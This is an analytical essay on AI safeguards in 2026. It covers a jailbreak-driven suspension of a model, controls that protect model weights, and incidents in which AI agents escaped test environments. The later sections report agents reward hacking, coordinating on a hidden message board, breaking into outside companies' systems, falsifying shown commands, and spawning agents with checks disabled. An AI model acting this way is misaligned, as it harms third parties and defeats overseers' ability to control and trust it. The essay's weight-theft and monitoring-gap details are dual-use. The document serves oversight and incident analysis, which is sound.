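Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents. She did not consider the technique a jailbreak and called the order an "own goal" because defenders need this kind of help. Her view deserves attention because she had seen the evidence, though Anthropic had chosen her to see it.

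If these tests are right, Amazon's finding was not dangerous. But the tests took days or weeks, and the government had to act before anyone outside Anthropic had checked the company's claim. A year earlier, Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. By the same logic, a short pause on Fable 5's cybersecurity answers while outsiders repeated the comparison would have been reasonable and far less disruptive than what followed.

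However, pausing a model after every reported jailbreak would be a bad idea. Most reported jailbreaks are minor, and competitors or pranksters could take a model offline by reporting one. The government's order was also much broader than the problem. It cut off people who used Fable 5 for law, literature or accounting, when the concern was hacking.

### Grading the finding on Anthropic's scale

The CJS scale had not been made public when the order came, but it is easy to apply to Amazon's finding. If weaker models can do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the capability gain is zero, so grading stops there and the finding is rated CJS-0.

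The result depends heavily on that zero, because a single point on that axis could move the finding well above the bottom of the scale. If graders decided that Fable 5 had given attackers a small advantage, perhaps by finding the flaws faster or more reliably, they would award one point and then have to score the other axes, where the finding would score higher. The technique had turned up several vulnerabilities, so it had some breadth. Anthropic described it as relatively simple, which suggests that it was easy to use. CNAS relays reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5 within days, so such techniques may not have been hard to find.

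Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but it does not show what Fable 5 would have found if Amazon's researchers had used the same technique on harder targets. The technique might have worked on those too. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. To check this, outsiders would need to try the technique on flaws that only a model of that class can find, and see whether the classifiers stopped it.

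The bigger problem is that Anthropic was evaluating its own failure. It wrote the scale after the incident, chose the models for the comparison, ran the tests and picked the outside expert, all while losing customers every day the model stayed offline. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and others can easily repeat the comparison because it is simple and Anthropic named the models it used. Anthropic's announcement also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That supports Anthropic's case, but the quotation comes from the company rather than from CAISI.

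A scale like this would be more convincing if someone other than the developer did the scoring, or if the developer and the person who reported the jailbreak scored it separately and published both results. Amazon is helping to draft the scale, so it could have been the first to try this on its own finding.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government allowed some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. This timeline does not show how long the repair took, because it also includes the negotiations and the joint review of the evidence, and Anthropic did not say when the classifier was ready.

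According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model may give information, but too little to help an attacker.

A small failure rate matters more when an attacker can retry. If the classifier blocked exactly 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because attempts with the same technique tend to fail for the same reason and repeated blocks on one account can alert the developer. The 99 per cent figure also covers only the reported technique. Peng and colleagues found that repairs worked much less well against altered attacks, and Anthropic published no figure for variants of Amazon's technique.

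Anthropic acknowledged that the repair, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found Fable 5 too restrictive before the suspension.

By Anthropic's own account, this was a poor trade. If the finding was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, blocking it made nobody safer and disrupted many programmers' work. The main benefit of the block was getting the model back online. When a government can shut a model down over a jailbreak, a developer has good reason to repair whatever officials have noticed, even if it ranks other jailbreaks higher.

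### How later models narrowed the margin

Over the next two months, Anthropic relaxed several of these restrictions. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that all its users could look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocked searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable versions that companies ship to customers. In August, it also narrowed Fable 5's margin for biology.

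Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same permission to search source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than Opus 5's, because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking and Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin.

Anthropic expected users of Claude Code to see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters than on Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from the new permission. If a filter interrupts a programmer ten times, and three of those are for searches that are now allowed, the rule change removes three interruptions without making the classifier any better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Anthropic describes the 60 per cent as a fall in false positives,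 which credits the classifier with the effect of the rule change as well. There is separate evidence that the classifier improved, since Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer requests than Fable 5 on a sample of purely defensive work drawn from real traffic.

The new permission probably covers much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. They had it find vulnerabilities, which Fable 5.1 may now do for users who have the source code. Users may also ask for inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not for working exploits. This fits Anthropic's claim that the June finding was harmless. It also means the company fixed a behaviour in June and deliberately allowed much of it by September.

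Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This is true of most commercial software, but not of open-source programs, such as the logging software that contained Log4Shell, whose code anyone can read. In July, Anthropic still wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other available model could find. Fable 5.1 is more capable and is allowed to search any source code, so the rule now depends on whether the code is source or compiled rather than on how hard the flaw is to find.

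### Did the narrower margin make jailbreaks easier?

The evidence so far suggests that it did not, or not by much. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI model without safeguards played the attacker and had up to 400 calls to get Fable 5.1 to complete a hacking task, such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacker could see when the classifiers blocked it and go back to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. This test provides better evidence than one that uses a fixed list of old attacks, because the attacker adapts to the safeguards.

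Outside testers also had little success. 10a Labs, a contractor, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, another testing company, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on tasks that each called for a working exploit of a known vulnerability. Its testers never got one from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, they produced a working exploit by dividing the task into requests that looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the dangerous parts. Anthropic played this down, saying it expected weaker models to do about as well unaided. If so, the capability gain on the CJS scale would again be zero. Anthropic had run that comparison after Amazon's report, but here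 it gave only an expectation. It could have tested this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks without help from Fable 5.1.

Seventy-four hours is also a short test. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in that time is compatible with a rate of up to one every 25 hours of similar effort. Anthropic reports that all this testing has produced no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak in Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of its scale, so this does not rule out that someone has found a jailbreak rated "high".

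## Running the controls that protect model weights

Repairing a classifier does not stop someone who has stolen the model weights. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic considered six kinds of attack. An attacker might get in through an employee's laptop, a supplier's software, an office or a cloud server, then expand their access and send the data out.

Anthropic's defences include two-person approval for access to weights, lists of permitted software and limits on how fast data can leave the network. A lab can learn how often staff need to bypass these controls only by using them every day.

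### Two-person approval

An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore still has to deceive or hack a colleague. The permission expires automatically.

This works only if the colleague reads the request carefully. Someone who has approved 500 legitimate requests will probably not spend long on the next one. Anthropic saw this happen with a similar check, in which employees approve commands that Claude Code proposes to run. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because employees almost never saw a malicious command and had stopped being careful. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more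 attention, but a company can test how carefully they are reviewed by submitting fake requests with poor reasons and counting the approvals.

The servers that handle customer requests need the weights all day, so they can't wait for a colleague to approve each use. Instead they have standing access, meaning permission that does not expire. A hacker who takes over an account with standing access may not need anyone's approval. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. That work began in April, so some employees still had such access nearly a year after ASL-3 started. Anthropic did not say how many accounts lost this access or how many still have it.

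### Lists of permitted software

An allowlist blocks every program that nobody has approved, including malware too new for antivirus software to recognise. Anthropic uses one on employees' devices, along with software that monitors for suspicious behaviour, and claims that the two together block the less sophisticated kinds of malware.

The claim is modest because an attacker can tamper with an approved program before it reaches the company, or misuse one already there. For example, programmers need tools that run scripts, and these tools will also run malicious scripts.

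Researchers try new software all the time. If approval takes a week, they will ask for an exemption or move the work to a less protected machine. The number of exempt laptops is therefore a better measure of the protection than the length of the list of approved software.

### Slowing down the copy

Anthropic described its limit on outgoing data as more experimental than its other controls. The limit works because model weights are very large and a thief has to move all of them.

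time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy everything | Copied after one day | Copied after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | about 28 hours | 86% | all of it |
| 1 megabyte a second | nearly 12 days | 9% | 26% |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | about 116 days | 0.9% | 2.6% |

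If staff take three days to notice and stop the theft, a thief copying the weights out at 10 megabytes a second gets all of them. At 1 megabyte a second, the thief gets only a quarter, which is probably of little use.

A thief could compress the weights first. Storing each number in a quarter of the space often reduces a model's ability only slightly. The smaller file would take just under three days to copy at 1 megabyte a second, so the staff in this example would be too late.

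The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the network. A thief who finds ten routes, each with its own limit of 1 megabyte a second, can copy the full terabyte in 28 hours. To set a limit that works, engineers have to find every route and learn what normally travels along it. Anthropic reported that building the limit had forced it to understand and control how data left its internal systems, which had helped it detect and respond to attacks. This benefit came before the limits were low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to copy the weights unnoticed. In May 2025, Anthropic still called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time to reach that point.

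By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. A team that needs an outgoing route has to ask for it, so engineers no longer have to find and close each unnecessary one.

The next step would be to cut the most sensitive systems off from outside networks altogether. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety targets, the company planned to finish a first study of such isolation by 15 May 2026. It postponed the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.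 It had not focused on the physical security that an isolated site would need.

### Exceptions, tests and audits

Companies grant exceptions when a control gets in the way of necessary work. If a company grants them at a steady rate, the number open at any time is:

open exceptions = exceptions granted per week × average number of weeks each stays open

A company that grants ten security exceptions a week and closes each after four weeks will have about 40 open at a time. Closing them after two weeks would reduce that to about 20 without refusing any requests. The total can be misleading, though, because one exception on a server that stores weights matters more than 20 on marketing laptops.

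In May 2025, Anthropic said it still had to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. It also wanted to measure better whether it closed exceptions on time, and to fix risks sooner after they appeared. It did not say how many exceptions were open. The weight security appendix in the February 2026 Anthropic Risk Report lists ten controls, such as hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, but also omits the number of open exceptions. The August report lists ten controls too, and rud.is notes that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which.

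Anthropic could publish how many exceptions are open and how long one typically takes to close without revealing where any of them are. It has good reason to hide the details, since a list of open exceptions would help a thief choose where to start.

Exceptions are also dangerous when people forget them. In a case that rud.is relays from the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. Staff found out when one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its offline monitoring still does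 not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack a company's systems, can reveal problems that nobody has recorded. For weight security, the most useful result is how long the hackers worked before anyone noticed. If they spend 40 hours copying out a dummy file undetected, a transfer limit that gives defenders 28 hours to notice a theft is too loose. Anthropic hires penetration testers and pays a bounty for flaws in its infrastructure, but its May 2025 report contains no results from either.

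Auditors examine whether a company has designed its controls well and whether staff follow them. Anthropic said outside audits of its first ASL-3 design had led to important suggestions, but did not say what they were. It also holds general security certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which auditors check how controls worked over a period. These certificates are evidence of competent ordinary security but weaker evidence that model weights are safe from theft, because the underlying standards are meant for companies of every kind and Anthropic had to extend them to cover that risk.

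By February 2026, Anthropic had also dropped its older policy's fixed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. Engineers can now replace a poor control without first amending the policy, but outsiders have less to check the company against.

### Staffing and the 2026 security effort

In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security. It reported 5.2 per cent in May 2025, counting "security-adjacent" roles, which it did not define. In a company of 1,000 people that would be 52, and reclassifying three of them would bring the share below 5 per cent. The figure also measures effort rather than protection, since a large team can still miss vulnerabilities.

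In April 2026 Anthropic decided that this effort was not enough, explaining that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using AI agents on a scale that older monitoring could not handle, and it was adding infrastructure quickly.

The lab moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early summer. The teams blocked outgoing traffic, reduced standing access, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old configurations.

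Stopping most product development is more convincing than a general promise to improve, because a company would do it only if it thought its security problems were serious. The pause also suggests that the security Anthropic had been running under ASL-3 no longer fitted the way it worked. Anthropic did not publish the criteria teams had to meet, so outsiders know only that most teams passed. Anthropic says the effort also missed external test environments, from which its models got into real organisations' systems.

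In the same month, Anthropic learned of the login key that contractors had obtained. According to rud.is, the company fixed the flaw behind it that day and said nobody had accessed the weights.

Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of an internal list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to that goal because it is building more of its own. The August Risk Report, as rud.is summarises it, predicts that thieves will have more reason to steal weights as other ways to misuse a model become harder. Stricter customer checks, for example, limit misuse through Anthropic's own service, which makes a stolen copy more valuable.

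According to the report, neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer can yet stop the most capable state attackers. Google DeepMind has raised its security target for misuse risks, but a target does not show how well its controls work in practice.

### The change to the insider rule

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its security had to stop. The previous version of the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

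"Sophisticated" here describes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can get it on request, whatever their skill. A brilliant hacker in the sales department without such access would not count.

Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not said how many employees could get such access or what counted as a system that processes weights, so the exclusion might cover a large share of its technical staff. Critics also argued that the exclusion weakened the defence against outsiders, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Employees can judge security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but this test is less useful if the standard does not require the company to stop them.

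Most seriously, the critics suspected that Anthropic changed the rule when it did because its security met the new standard but not the old one. If so, the company might have been violating its own policy before 14 May, because the policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it. The critics allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, and gave Anthropic credit for publishing the change.

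Anthropic argued that stolen weights add little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers, and that the dangers of a model able to do entry-level AI research do not depend on theft. The first point is reasonable, since few amateurs could recruit an Anthropic engineer to steal the weights. But someone else might steal the model for commercial reasons and pass it on, and it could then reach amateurs. The critics replied to the second point that a stolen model of this kind could greatly speed up a less careful developer's work.

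Anthropic also called the activation proactive, but that does not answer the charge about timing, since doubt alone made the standard compulsory.

Later evidence gives the critics some support. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If it could not stop such insiders then, it probably could not have done so nine months earlier, at least without temporary measures. Whether it broke its policy depends on what temporary measures it had and when it concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, neither of which is in its report on the activation.

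The cuts to standing access in 2026 reduced the number of accounts a thief could use immediately. But they may not have reduced the number of employees the standard excludes as sophisticated insiders, because that group still includes anyone who can request temporary access.

### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Theft of model weights can be hard to detect because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The thief also has good reason to keep quiet and can run the copy where the developer cannot see it. A jailbreak, by contrast, passes through the developer's own service, where staff have some chance of finding it.

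How much a year without a known theft should reassure anyone depends on how likely staff would have been to notice one:

chance that an unseen theft happened = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Here *p* is the chance of a theft before looking at the year's record, and *d* is the chance that staff would notice a theft. If *p* is 10 per cent and *d* is 90 per cent, a year with no detected theft lowers the chance that one occurred to about 1 per cent. If *d* is 50 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If *d* is only 10 per cent, the chance is still about 9 per cent, so the year's record is hardly evidence that no theft occurred.

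A lab can have no record of a problem because nothing was recording it. The setting that left the biological classifiers off on Anthropic's contractor platforms also turned off their log. Members of Congress raised a similar concern about the outside test environments. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked whether anyone had seen unexpected outgoing traffic there before 23 July 2026, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. They said Anthropic's first response had not addressed their earlier question about unusual activity.

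Legal reporting duties have the same limit. Anthropic (2026) proposes that lawmakers treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident, but a company can report only the thefts it notices.

Companies can use decoys to improve their chances of noticing attempts to steal model weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included fake model weights as bait, and its 2025 report lists similar decoys among its controls. No employee needs the fake files, so opening them is immediately suspicious.

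Anthropic has also begun to sign its models' outputs internally, so that it can check which weights produced them. According to Anthropic, this has already caught one extremely rare, harmless glitch, which is some evidence that the check works on real traffic. But the check is meant to reveal whether someone has altered or replaced a model. It would not detect a thief who only copies the weights, because copying doesn't change the original model's output.

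## Investigating incidents in testing and training

Most of the safeguards that developers put in place in 2025 target people, either customers who ask for dangerous help or thieves who want the model weights. But in the most serious incidents of summer 2026, AI models themselves broke into outside organisations' systems during safety tests, while trying to complete tasks that their developers or testers had set.

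Developers turn off misuse filters when testing a model's hacking skills so they can measure its full ability. The test environment is then the main safeguard that keeps the model from affecting anyone outside the test.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software, and used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials and some private data. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended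 to release.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case. All four happened in test environments that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

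| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Attacked the real company in four separate runs, reading user data and deleting records in at least one |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model could reach a real public software registry | Published a malicious package there, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one victim's login to enter its database |
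| Internal research model | The target shut down after 24 hours | Looked for other targets, broke into one company's systems, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model had cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside system and read one person's information |

AISI, the UK's testing institute, reported an incident from its own tests on 4 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and the model misused it, so a better-sealed environment would not have been a remedy.

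### How OpenAI reconstructed the breach

For its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI reconstructed the agents' movements and had the security firm CrowdStrike check key findings. It also ran AI monitors over millions of past training and test runs. The monitors examined the models' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

The reconstruction revealed a series of missed warnings:

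- 12 May: An agent in training leaves a note on the software service, asking other agents for a missing file.
- Late May: An internal team notices an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym agents that are using the service as a message board, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop.
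- 5 July: After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the service. They rebuild it and revoke the agents' credentials.
- 7 July: Hacking tests resume.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 19 July: Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test.

OpenAI's main failure was therefore in internal communication. Some staff knew about the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that it existed or why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened.

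The report is more informative about the agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

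OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Some agents had earned rewards by tampering with their environment instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Attempts to probe the environment became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. This makes training a plausible cause, but OpenAI found the pattern retrospectively, using monitors it had tuned to this incident. Training the same model with and without the faulty tasks would be a stronger test.

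### METR's review of the agents

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

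OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flags honestly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack, because the agents already had them.

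Some agents tried to disguise what they had done. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications, in which the agent had run a different command from the one shown. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. Either way, investigators should compare transcripts with a separate record of what the computer ran.

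METR had too much material to read, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. It also missed a small part of the agents' communication. Its first visit lasted only two days, and OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, after METR pointed out gaps.

OpenAI decided which dates the review would cover, and METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's response, so the review cannot explain why staff let the test continue in June.

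OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledges making some drafting decisions to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but stands by its conclusions.

The review appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. A commenter there blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

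### Anthropic's search of old test runs

On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 past test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified the first three incidents a day later. On 27 July it contacted the affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so without the search these incidents might never have been discovered.

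Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. Anthropic's routine monitoring sampled 0.2 per cent of this traffic, so the sample had about a 1.2 per cent chance of including at least one of the six.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to select the transcripts for the search, and the agent missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August while gathering material for a separate METR review of Anthropic's incidents. They found the fourth break-in, from January, among the missed runs.

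Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

### What a retrospective search can miss

A search like this finds an incident only if it succeeds at every step:

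share of incidents found = share in the searched records × share the first scan passes on × share the reviewer recognises

If the records contain 95 per cent of all incidents, the first scan passes on 90 per cent of those, and the reviewer recognises 80 per cent of the incidents it receives, the search finds about 68 per cent of all incidents. If it finds four, there were probably about six.

Anthropic's July search failed at the first step, but the last step can fail too, because an AI reviewer may accept the model's explanation for its actions. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, in which the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

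Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check. A search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would still catch all four about one time in 20. All four also involved hacking exercises from the same supplier, so a search could find them reliably and still miss an incident of another kind.

### Replaying the transcripts

In July, Anthropic blamed the test setup more than the models, arguing that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

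Anthropic then tested this explanation by restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. It withdrew much of what it had said. In an assessment last updated on 10 September, it attributed the incidents to the models' recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

Mythos 5 was the clearest case. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems at about 1 per cent of its steps.

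Anthropic also added stronger evidence just as the model was about to commit to its plan. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

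The hopeful sign from July turned out to be partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the point where the research model had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

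Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it engaged with the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. When Anthropic added a notice to the system that access was forbidden, the rate fell to 23 per cent, and nearly all of that engagement was limited to reading. An explicit ban in the instructions reduced the rate to zero.

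These replays are much better evidence than a model's own account of why it acted, but they don't settle what Mythos 5 "believed". Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what that question means. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It relied on AI graders for most of the scoring and has not studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

### Pauses and the conditions for resuming

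Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided whether each workload could safely restart. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. Staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down by 23 July, but six days later they found another version still running.

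On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned RL run until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety. OpenAI said it was also worried about the hacking ability of its coming model Astra, so the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. We therefore can't tell whether the breach alone would have led to the pause.

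Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. By 31 August, both kinds of test had resumed with new protections, and most RL had resumed too. Some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own, though they were narrower than OpenAI's. The claim was hard to defend even when Anthropic made it, because three of its incidents were already public.

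Both companies tied the restarts to specific protections, such as stronger isolation and live monitoring. This is better than setting a date, which can arrive before the repair is finished. But neither published a test that an environment had to pass, such as withstanding a certain number of hours of attack, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the conditions were.

### Sealing the test environments

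In July, one shared service let OpenAI's agents both communicate with each other and escape. OpenAI removed that service from the affected research environment and now requires risky code to run on isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent escape.

Anthropic's problem was simpler, because its models had found the door open. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

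- run hacking tests without internet access by default, and check this before each one;
- have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox;
- confirm that the task can be solved;
- spell out which systems the model may touch, as instructions rather than descriptions ("You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access");
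- monitor the run live and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

The advice on wording takes almost no effort to follow, and it follows from what happened. Anthropic's prompts had described the environment incorrectly, and the models could use that description to explain away whatever they found. An instruction to stay offline, however, still applies even if someone has misconfigured the network.

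Confirming that a task can be solved is harder. Tests for the most capable models need tasks at the limit of what anyone can do, and the only sure way to show that a software flaw is exploitable may be to exploit it. Giving the model a reliable way to quit would probably help more. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an option to end the task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times before or during its break-in, but the command did not work. Anthropic's list for testers does not include providing a working way to quit.

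### Wider monitoring

Before July, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many of its main training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the breach. It now requires this monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors that read the model's internal activity check every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators.

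OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Anthropic's biology classifiers added about 1 per cent, but they only assessed customers' requests. A monitor for agents has to track long chains of actions, many of which are harmless individually.

The most useful change is a rule for responding to alerts. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call team saw the message board and let the test run. Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let a test continue.

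On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's own systems and took control of a research cluster. The first of these steps came 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a pause within an hour would have prevented all of them, assuming that staff had treated the alert as top priority.

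Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if the model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The classifier then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that such blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, though the designers already knew about that behaviour.

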